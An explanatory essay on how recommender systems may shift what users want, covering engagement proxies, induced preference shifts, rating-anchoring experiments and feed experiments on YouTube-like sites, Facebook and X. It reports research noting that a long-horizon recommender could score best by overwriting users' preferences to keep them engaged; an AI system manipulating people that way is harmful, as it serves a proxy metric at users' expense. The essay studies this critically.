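# Recommender systems that shift user preferences, and how to judge them without a fixed true objective

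## What a recommender optimizes, and what it means for the true objective to move

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large collection a person sees, and in what order. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and pick the next video on YouTube, song on Spotify and profile on Tinder. Companies train them mostly to increase clicks, likes, watch time and other easily recorded behaviour, on the assumption that people click on what they want. That assumption can fail because people sometimes click on things they do not want. It can also fail because what people see changes what they want, and then it is no longer obvious what recommending well would mean. Research on such changes includes laboratory experiments, trials on live platforms, mathematical models, simulations and philosophy.

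### From a million items to one click

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 candidates that the user might care about. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one creator does not fill the screen.

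The ranking score matters most here. The model predicts how likely the user is to do various things with an item, and the system adds the predictions up with weights. A simplified version, which Brown reproduces, looks like this:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on the item. Suppose a recipe video has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance each of a comment and a share. Without dwell time and the penalties, it scores 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.33. A video that starts arguments, with a 5 percent chance of a like, 10 percent of a comment and 3 percent of a share, scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65. It ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the recipe video.

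Real systems work the same way. X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and updated it in May. According to X's documentation (2026), the feed draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts that a similarity search finds across the rest of the platform. A neural network then uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of fifteen actions. Most are signs of interest, such as a repost or a click. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, which push a post down.

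When the user clicks on an item, the click enters the user's history, which the system uses to make its next predictions, and becomes training data for later versions of the model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, presents this as a loop in which behaviour produces data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see influences their behaviour. A system's *recommender policy* is the rule it uses to pick which items to show a user, given that user's history.

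### The ordinary gap

*Engagement* means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Engineers use it as a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity they train a system on in place of what they or the users care about. The *true objective* is what the proxy stands in for, which here is how good the recommendations are by the user's own preferences. The formula's penalties for clickbait show that platforms do not optimize engagement alone, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) names predicted clicks, shares and likes as the main target of feed algorithms.

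Suppose someone opens a video app at 11:30 p.m., taps on a celebrity clip, and puts the phone down at 1 a.m., wishing they had gone to bed earlier. The app records ninety minutes of watch time, which may make this the best session of the week by that measure, even though the user considers it the worst.

Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops on another for twelve seconds, and lists six explanations that would all leave the same trace in the log. For example, the user may enjoy such videos, or may have found this one eye-catching but think the whole genre is a waste of time. The user may also have hate-watched it, or stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking.

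This can happen even when a platform's only aim is to make users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform and compares it to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. In the model, an impulsive part of the user reacts to each item first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise a slower, forward-looking part decides whether to stay. After each item there is some chance that this slower part has had enough and gains nothing more from the session. A user who has had enough still watches p/(1 − p) more items on average, which is one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. Sessions get longer when the content gets better, but also when it gets harder to stop watching, and a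 platform that looks only at session length cannot tell which has happened.

Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phones that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. That is decent evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. The evidence on ranking is more mixed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to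 see tweets like it. Users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what users wanted to see on Twitter in February 2023, and for politics it selected tweets they wanted less.

### When the feed changes the user

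All of this assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed and the platform fails to meet them. A *fixed-reward testbed* rests on the same assumption. It is a test environment whose designers know the true objective, which stays the same whatever the system does, so they can compute both the proxy score and the true score and compare them. Such testbeds are useful for studying the ordinary gap between the two scores, but they leave out the possibility that the user changes.

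In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) allow a user's preferences to change. They write the preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and describe each item by a matching list, x_t. The value of the item to the user is the sum of the products, u_t·x_t. If u never changed, one could compare two policies by adding up the values each produced. But the two policies can leave the same user with different preferences, and the comparison may then depend on which preferences are used to judge it. In the slides for the paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a single group of users whom different recommenders move to different places on a line from sensationalized news to dry journalism.

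Suppose a reader values dry reporting at 6 and sensational stories at 5. After a month of sensational stories, she would value them at 9 and dry reporting at 3. After a month of dry reporting, she would instead value it at 8 and sensational stories at 2. Which feed serves her better depends on which of her preferences we use. The dry feed wins 6 to 5 by her initial preferences, but the sensational feed wins 9 to 8 if we score each feed by the preferences it produces. After either month, she would rate the feed she didn't get far lower than the one she did.

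The preferences used to judge the recommender now depend on the recommender itself. Better surveys would narrow the ordinary gap between what is measured and what the user wants, but they do not solve this problem, because a survey at the end of the month also reflects what the feed did during the month. Measuring engagement does not solve it either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged. A system that plans many steps ahead may even score best by doing something similar.

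### Four things called "preference"

To judge whether recommenders shift preferences, we first need to know what "preference" means. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls the term "unconscionably vague" because researchers use it for orderings of options, beliefs, moods and psychological traits. We need to separate four senses here: a hidden variable that predicts choices, a stated liking, a belief about what an item is like, and a considered value. If Nadia starts watching cooking videos after they turn up in her feed, for example, it may not be clear which of these has changed.

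In much technical work, a preference is a hidden variable, a number that the researcher infers from choices. Carroll and colleagues describe theirs as "a latent for instantaneous behavior". If bright thumbnails catch Nadia's eye and tapping on them becomes a habit, that number rises, even if she would still give cooking videos the same three stars as before. The inference also depends on an assumption about how people choose. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Nadia's taps are equally consistent with loving cooking videos and choosing carefully, and with being indifferent to them and tapping on whatever is brightest.

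A stated liking is what Nadia reports when someone asks. Economists call this a stated preference, as opposed to the preference her choices supposedly reveal. Her stated liking could rise from three stars to four while her viewing stays the same, because she has ten minutes on the bus and spends them on football. People do not always report their preferences accurately, and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

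Beliefs are also distinct from likes and values. Nadia discovers that the long baking videos she always skipped are patient, step-by-step lessons. She has no oven, so she still skips them, and she likes and values the same things as before. If she had owned an oven, she might have started watching, and in the log this would have looked like a new taste, even though she had only learned what the videos contain.

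Finally, Nadia may come to think that she ought to cook more and watch other people cook less. She still taps on the videos and enjoys them, but her considered values have changed: on reflection, she has a different view of which desires she should act on. Philosophers call such attitudes second-order desires, and Ashton and Franklin call them meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't.

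These distinctions are easy to lose, partly because careful authors use "preference" to mean different things. Kleinberg and colleagues use it for what the user's thoughtful, forward-looking self wants, and they treat behaviour as departing from it. Carroll and colleagues use it for what produces the behaviour, apart from some randomness. "The recommender changed her preferences" is therefore a claim about her reflective judgement in the first paper and about her next click in the second. Lerman complains that existing work often conflates behaviour, preference and value. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*, arguing that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

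In practice, one finding can have several explanations. Suppose that after a month of feeds heavy with cooking, people click on cooking videos a fifth more often. They may have acquired a taste or a habit, or learned which channels are good. Or they may not have changed, and the system may have gotten better at finding cooking videos they would have clicked on all along. Ashton and Franklin note that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned or the users have changed.

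### Shifts, and who would have changed anyway

A *preference shift* is any change over time in what a user wants or values, whatever its cause. Suppose Nadia's interest in cooking videos rose from 2 to 7 on some scale, but would have reached 5 without the recommender because she moved into a flat with a decent kitchen that spring. The rise from 2 to 5 is the *natural shift*, the change that would have happened without the recommender's policy. The remaining 2 points are the *induced shift*, the additional change due to the policy.

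This much is easy, but the 5 is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. Nadia lived through only one spring. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how preferences would evolve in a user who could see and digest all the available content. No such user exists, so they substitute one who receives random recommendations. This is a reasonable substitute, but a random feed can also influence preferences. It might bore Nadia so much that she loses interest in cooking, which would make the ordinary recommender's influence look larger than it would next to, say, a plain chronological list. Any figure for an induced shift is relative to an alternative like these, and the choice of alternative can change the figure considerably.

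To judge whether a measured shift was for the better, we also have to choose *reference preferences*, the preferences we use to score an outcome. They might be Nadia's initial preferences, her current ones at each moment, or her final ones. A feed full of cooking is poor by her initial preferences but good by her final ones.

Influencing people's preferences is not in itself harmful. Teachers change what their students want, and so do friends with good taste in music. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. On the account of autonomy they draw on, learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not. One author of the meta-preferences paper dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that brought this about would help that person, while one built to prevent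 all preference change would hinder them. Carroll and colleagues also do not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

Brown gives the more serious case of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding because House treated the suggestions as something to think about rather than as a verdict. But the same process can mislead, as in a case Brown invented. Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a feed full of conservative religious content, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her family. The system may have picked the content because of her neighbourhood.

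## Controlled experiments on whether recommendations change what people like

Nobody can observe how Nadia's interests would have developed without her recommender, but researchers can randomly assign a few hundred people to different recommendations and compare the groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a large enough difference between them must come from the recommendations. That difference is an average induced shift, relative to whatever the comparison group saw.

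Several of these experiments change only the predicted user rating that the recommender shows beside each item.

### Ratings move toward the number on the screen

In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users of a film recommender to re-rate films. Some users saw no prediction. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point. Users who saw no prediction were fairly consistent (60 percent, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan). Users tended to rate a film higher than before when the displayed rating had been raised, and lower when it had been lowered. The study also found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions.

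These people had watched the films before the experiment began, so the false number cannot have changed how much they enjoyed watching them. It may have changed what they remembered, or how they turned that memory into a rating.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested people who had just watched something. They expected *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little away from it. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people's estimates of quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations shifted toward a number a wheel of fortune had just produced.

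A 2011 workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars, with half stars allowed. Most of them saw a made-up prediction, presented as the recommender's, that they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5. Viewers who saw 4.5 before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and viewers who saw 1.5 before it gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The 0.70-star gap between the 4.5 and 1.5 groups is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

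The second experiment used 197 new people and a real recommender, trained on the first group's ratings. The recommender picked a show that the person had not seen and displayed its actual prediction, that prediction plus or minus 1.5 stars, or nothing. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the actual prediction among people shown a raised prediction and 0.12 below it among those shown a lowered one. In the third experiment, 61 people rated 40 jokes with predictions beside them. The researchers left ten predictions unchanged and raised or lowered the rest by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Ratings shifted by about 0.35 stars for each star of change in the prediction, and this proportion was similar for small and large changes. The correlation between these changes and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

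On the same measure, ratings moved by 0.23 stars for each star of change in the displayed number in the first experiment, and by 0.17 in the second. So the effect was between a sixth and a third of the change in the displayed number. The second experiment used only shows with predicted ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, to leave room on the scale for the false numbers, so the effect may be smaller for shows that people love or hate.

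Ratings shifted by a displayed prediction matter even if nobody's taste changed, because the recommender learns from them. Suppose a user would have rated a film 3, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and she enters 3.33. The system's recorded error shrinks from 1 star to 0.67, so it looks more accurate than it is. It then uses the 3.33 to predict what else she will like.

### A changed answer, a changed evening or a changed taste

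Someone who saw the 4.5 and gave the sitcom four stars may have enjoyed it as much as she would have anyway, but picked a higher number. She may have enjoyed it more because she expected something good. Or she may have acquired a taste for this kind of comedy and will look for more of it next month.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a person's rating of a film as a sum, which helps to keep these apart:

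rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously this person rates films, and τ is how well this film suits this person. ε covers whatever is specific to the occasion, including the viewer's mood and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. A lasting change of taste is a change in τ. If the viewer only enjoys the film more that evening, or only rates it more generously that time, the change belongs in ε and need not carry over to the next occasion. A change in μ is unlikely to explain the results of the joke experiment, because the same people rated some jokes higher and others lower, depending on the number shown beside them.

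A rating entered straight after viewing adds all four terms together, so we can't tell from it which one changed. Adomavicius and colleagues also showed some viewers the made-up number only after the episode had ended, when it could no longer affect how they experienced it. The gap between the high and low groups was still 0.55 stars, against 0.70 for people who saw the number first. This suggests that most of the effect occurs while people are deciding what rating to give. But the comparison is rough, with only about thirty people per group. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference between the two gaps could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 stars, so seeing a high number first may still have made people enjoy the episode somewhat more.

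Trust in the recommender may matter too. When the message described the system as in an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups fell to 0.25 stars, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect is not purely numerical, since a number from a wheel of fortune would influence ratings whether or not anyone trusted the wheel. This is plausible, because a viewer who can't decide between three stars and four might reasonably give some weight to a prediction based on her ratings. However, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the evidence that trust matters is weaker than the evidence for anchoring.

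### Prices and purchases

Naming a price is a harder test of preference than giving a star rating, at least if people have to pay the price they name. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same group asked people to name prices for digital songs. Participants first rated at least 50 songs, then saw star ratings beside songs they did not own. In the first experiment the researchers assigned the stars at random, and in the second they added errors to real predictions. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

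In all three experiments, participants offered more for songs displayed with more stars. *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), a summary from the Carlson School at some of the researchers' own university, puts the effect at 10 to 15 percent per extra star. The regressions in the appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* imply about 18 percent in the first experiment, 13 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. They also imply that participants in the third experiment offered roughly 80 percent more for a song when the system's real prediction was one star higher, so differences in taste affected offers much more than false stars did.

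The third experiment counts against the simple explanation that people used the stars only to guess what an unfamiliar song was like, because they had just heard the song. But people also have to come up with a price on the spot, and a displayed number can anchor a price just as it can anchor a rating. Paying more for a song does not show that the buyer enjoyed it more, and it is even weaker evidence that she will want similar songs later.

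In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) studied which songs people chose rather than how they rated them. They offered 1,107 participants, mostly Italian university students, ten American hits from 1968 that almost none of them knew. Each participant had €1.98 to spend, enough for two songs at 99 cents each. Some saw star ratings or download counts based on a control group's choices. Others, after picking a first song, saw a recommendation for a second that was popular with people who had made the same first choice. None of this had a noticeable effect on which songs people bought, although it did get them to listen more. Position on the screen mattered, and so did replacing the grid of songs with a scrolling list that showed only three at a time.

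This result could be consistent with the pricing experiments if displayed numbers mostly affect the numbers people give in reply. That is only a guess, because the designs differ in other ways too. The stars in the Italian experiment accurately reflected what other students had bought, whereas those in the pricing experiments were random or deliberately wrong. Participants also spent almost 17 minutes on ten songs. People scrolling through thousands of items can't be that careful, and may rely more on whatever the recommender puts first.

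### Asking again later

The researchers could test whether tastes had changed by bringing the sitcom viewers back a month later and asking them to rate the episode again without seeing the prediction. If the prediction had affected only their answers or their enjoyment on the first day, the groups shown high and low predictions should now give similar ratings. Some people might remember their first rating and repeat it, so an even better test would have them choose among comedies they had never seen.

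Adomavicius and colleagues collected all their ratings immediately, and they leave for future research how far a steady supply of biased recommendations could influence people. The delay in the experiment by Cosley and colleagues came between watching the film and seeing the false number, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the effect of the number lasts.

Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, recommended musical artists with different explanations, such as the artist's overall popularity or popularity among the user's friends, and asked people how likely they were to try each artist. When people listened and rated the artists a few days later, the ratings no longer differed detectably by explanation. The likelihood people first gave correlated only weakly with their later ratings (0.17). This is indirect evidence that the influence of recommendations fades,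 because the researchers varied explanations rather than showing false ratings, and people did not listen to the music until the later rating.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't make up their tastes on the spot. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues found 551 cases in which the member rated the film at least a day later. The member's guess had a correlation of 0.69 with that rating, compared with 0.34 for the site's own prediction. The correlation was 0.67 for films that members had rated years earlier and now reported as unseen. Those guesses came after the ratings, so people sticking to their guesses cannot explain that correlation. People seem to bring fairly stable tastes to a film, which a rating shown on the screen is unlikely to overturn in one evening. Years of recommendations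 could still have helped to form those tastes.

The experiments with displayed numbers are therefore good evidence that the numbers shift people's ratings and fair evidence that they shift the prices people are willing to pay, but they do not establish that the numbers change what people like.

### Twenty-three minutes of partisan video

Another approach is to change which items people see and then ask them about something other than those items. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 Americans and more than 130,000 manipulated recommendations.

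In the first three experiments, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four more, drawn from YouTube's recommendations for that video. The participant picked one, got four new recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in all. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations agreed with the last video's side and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed it. Participants who were liberal or conservative on the issue always started with a video from their own side, while the researchers assigned moderates a starting side at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Surveys measured attitudes to the policy a week before the session and immediately after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

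Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But the menu alone could account for this. Because it offered more of one side, even someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. To find out whether the session had changed anyone's taste, the researchers would have had to offer the slanted-menu and balanced-menu groups the same menu afterwards.

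The slanted menu also changed how long some moderates watched. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer, and in another, those who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

The slanted menu barely changed viewers' attitudes. The three experiments allow twelve comparisons between the slanted and balanced menus, one for each of four groups of viewers in each experiment. Only two showed a statistically significant shift in views on the policy, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The surveys could detect persuasion, because they showed that the side of the starting video shifted moderates' views somewhat. That effect appeared with the slanted menu but was not discernible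 with the balanced one, which hints that the slanted menu reinforced the starting video, even though the menu's own effect was mostly too small to detect.

Critics of YouTube such as Zeynep Tufekci had described a "rabbit hole" in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. In the recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected from YouTube, extreme videos instead tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. The team's preprint, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), covered only the first three experiments. In May 2024 the researchers ran a fourth, using rabbit holes they put together themselves. They showed 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. They detected no difference between the two kinds of sequence in their effect on people's views, although almost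 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new.

A null result excludes only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. The smallest shifts that the first three experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.04, equivalent to 16 percent of them moving one step on every five-point question. These results are strong evidence that one slanted session does not radicalize typical viewers on these two issues. The session was not unusually short for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments did change people's attitudes.

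Smaller effects could still add up. If each session moved a viewer by 0.005, experiments of this size would not detect it, but fifty such sessions could move her by 0.25, a full step on every question. But the effects might instead wear off overnight or cancel out. The average effect can also be small even if a few people change a lot. If 2 percent of viewers moved by half the length of the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect reliably.

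The site was also simpler than YouTube because its recommendations depended on the video a participant had just watched, not on their personal history. This may matter more than the length of the session. A recommender that learns from someone for months might discover what influences that particular person, and an experiment without personalized recommendations can't detect this. A longer experiment would be hard to run. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people even for 23 minutes of video, and they suspect they were close to the limit of what online survey panels can supply. To study months of exposure, researchers have to use live platforms, where people are already watching.

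## Experiments on live feeds and political opinions

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta let academics experiment on the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues left some users on the normal feed and gave others a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. After three months, they detected no effect on users' political attitudes. They published this result in 2023, and later researchers have had to explain it.

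According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people who kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user in the US, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological group thus spent about a fifth less time than the algorithm group. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15 percent more political content, 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 percent less uncivil content than the algorithmic feed. Untrustworthy and uncivil posts each made up only about 3 percent of feeds, so these were large changes to a small part of what people saw. The switch did not significantly change people's political knowledge, their polarization on issues, or their *affective polarization*, which is how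 much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), had a similar result. In a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, told the radio programme Marketplace that a two-year experiment might have produced a different result from the three-month one, and that people were also hearing about the election on television and radio. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment could not measure how ranking affects what people post. If outrage stopped attracting attention, people might post less of it, which would change every feed, including the chronological ones.

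Another possible explanation is that the participants were already used to the algorithm when the experiment began. The researchers therefore learned what happens when the algorithm is taken away, but not what it does to people who have been living without it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. "For you" reordered those posts, hid some, and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Researchers could therefore run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one tab.

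Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did this with 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 percent of them were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and surveyed them before and after. This amounts to two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. Two of the survey results look like this:

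| Feed at the start | Assigned feed | People | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks on the algorithm, people who had started on the chronological feed answered much like people who had been on the algorithm all along. People who had started on the algorithm gave much the same answers whether they stayed on it or were switched to the chronological feed. Slightly fewer people answered the questions about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

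With so many survey questions, some differences would appear by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift was similar for policy priorities (0.11), where people gave more weight to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and for pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine (0.12). It was a little smaller for views on the Trump investigations (0.08).

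Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 toward the conservative side, a change that could easily be due to chance. Three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the other, so a lack of data doesn't explain the small effect. The published p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a move of 0.12 back in the liberal direction. The two effects would add up to zero if switching off undid switching on, but they add up to 0.14, about 2.9 times the standard error, so the asymmetry is probably real.

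Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

These estimates compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it. In the final survey, 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among people who ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89 percent were on their assigned feed. Because some people did not always use their assigned feed, the estimates are probably a little too small.

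Dropouts are a more serious worry. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 1,078 (18 percent) did not finish the last one. The paper also reports attrition of 21.8 percent, probably because that figure includes people who received an assignment but abandoned the first survey. The rate hardly differed between the two assigned feeds, but people who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who kept theirs (22.7 against 20.9 percent). If liberals who disliked the algorithm were the ones who left, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. Gauthier and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, a method that removes the highest or lowest answers from the group that lost fewer people to show how far selective dropout could have moved a result. They concluded that dropouts do not explain their findings.

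The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. But only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, and splitting them by party leaves groups too small for a reliable test.

### The accounts people kept

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers had the extension save the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6 percent of the chronological ones. Liberal posts were about twice as common in both, at 33.0 and 32.0 percent. The feeds differed more in who was posting: news organizations accounted for 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feeds and 26.7 percent of the chronological ones, while political activists accounted for 27.3 and 21.5 percent.

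People who switched to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31), and conservative activists in particular, by 0.18. They were not detectably more likely to follow liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed.

This could explain the asymmetry. Suppose the algorithm shows a user a post by an activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows him, so his posts will still appear in her chronological feed if she later turns the algorithm off. The extension data fit this explanation. At the end of the experiment, the chronological tabs of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A user's chronological feed thus partly reflects what the algorithm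 showed her earlier, which complicates its use as a baseline.

It could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. Facebook users whose algorithmic feed was turned off kept the friends, pages and groups they had added while using it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people quit Facebook, and so lost those sources too, have found larger effects. Quitting reduced political polarization in 2018. In 2020 it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

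This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself. The data on follows cover only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, because the rest did not share their account names or the researchers could not collect their lists. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and they were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more interested in hard news than those who started on the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot adjust for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. People who chose to turn the algorithm off may react more strongly than others to having it on.

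No participant in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not test whether the shift in views would reverse. News coverage nevertheless described it as irreversible. The researchers could test this by giving users of the chronological feed the algorithm for seven weeks, taking it away for another seven, and then asking the same questions.

### A changed person or a changed supply of posts

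In the interview *Social Networks*, T-invariant asked Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the four researchers, whether this "ratchet effect" works mainly through the accounts people follow or reaches deeper into their beliefs. Zhuravskaya pointed to the accounts, and said that the experiment could not show how long the effect lasts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, similarly argues that the algorithm appears to work by amplifying engaging content, which users then choose to follow, and not by persuading them directly.

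That explanation is incomplete, because people's answers about Trump and Ukraine also changed. Someone influenced those answers, even if it was an activist whose account the algorithm only recommended. The open question is whether the new opinions last only while users keep seeing the new posts. A user who reads every day that the investigations of Trump are political may say so in a survey, then stop saying so a month after she unfollows the people telling her. Or she may have been convinced, and would keep the opinion after unfollowing them. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions while the new accounts were still in people's feeds, so their data fit both possibilities. To distinguish between them, researchers could remove the new follows for a random half of the users and survey everyone again later.

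The follows are also ambiguous. They may show a new taste for conservative activists, or users may have found people they would have liked all along. The chronological feed shows only accounts that a user already follows and whatever those accounts repost, so it gives users less chance to find new ones. If the algorithm only helped people find accounts, we might expect them to have followed more liberal activists too, since it promoted both kinds. They did not, and Zhuravskaya takes this as an indirect sign that right-wing content is more engaging. But liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by two to one in the chronological feeds, so users who like liberal activists may have had fewer left to discover.

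The researchers also can't say whether X favoured conservative posts on purpose. An algorithm built only to increase engagement would produce the same feed if conservative posts kept people on the site longer.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether changing the ranking of posts on X would affect the attitudes of existing users. It would have no effect if long exposure to the algorithm had fixed those attitudes for good. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; *Science* published the final version in 2025 under a different title). They recruited Democrats and Republicans whose "For You" feeds contained at least 5 percent political content, and 1,256 of them completed the ten-day study.

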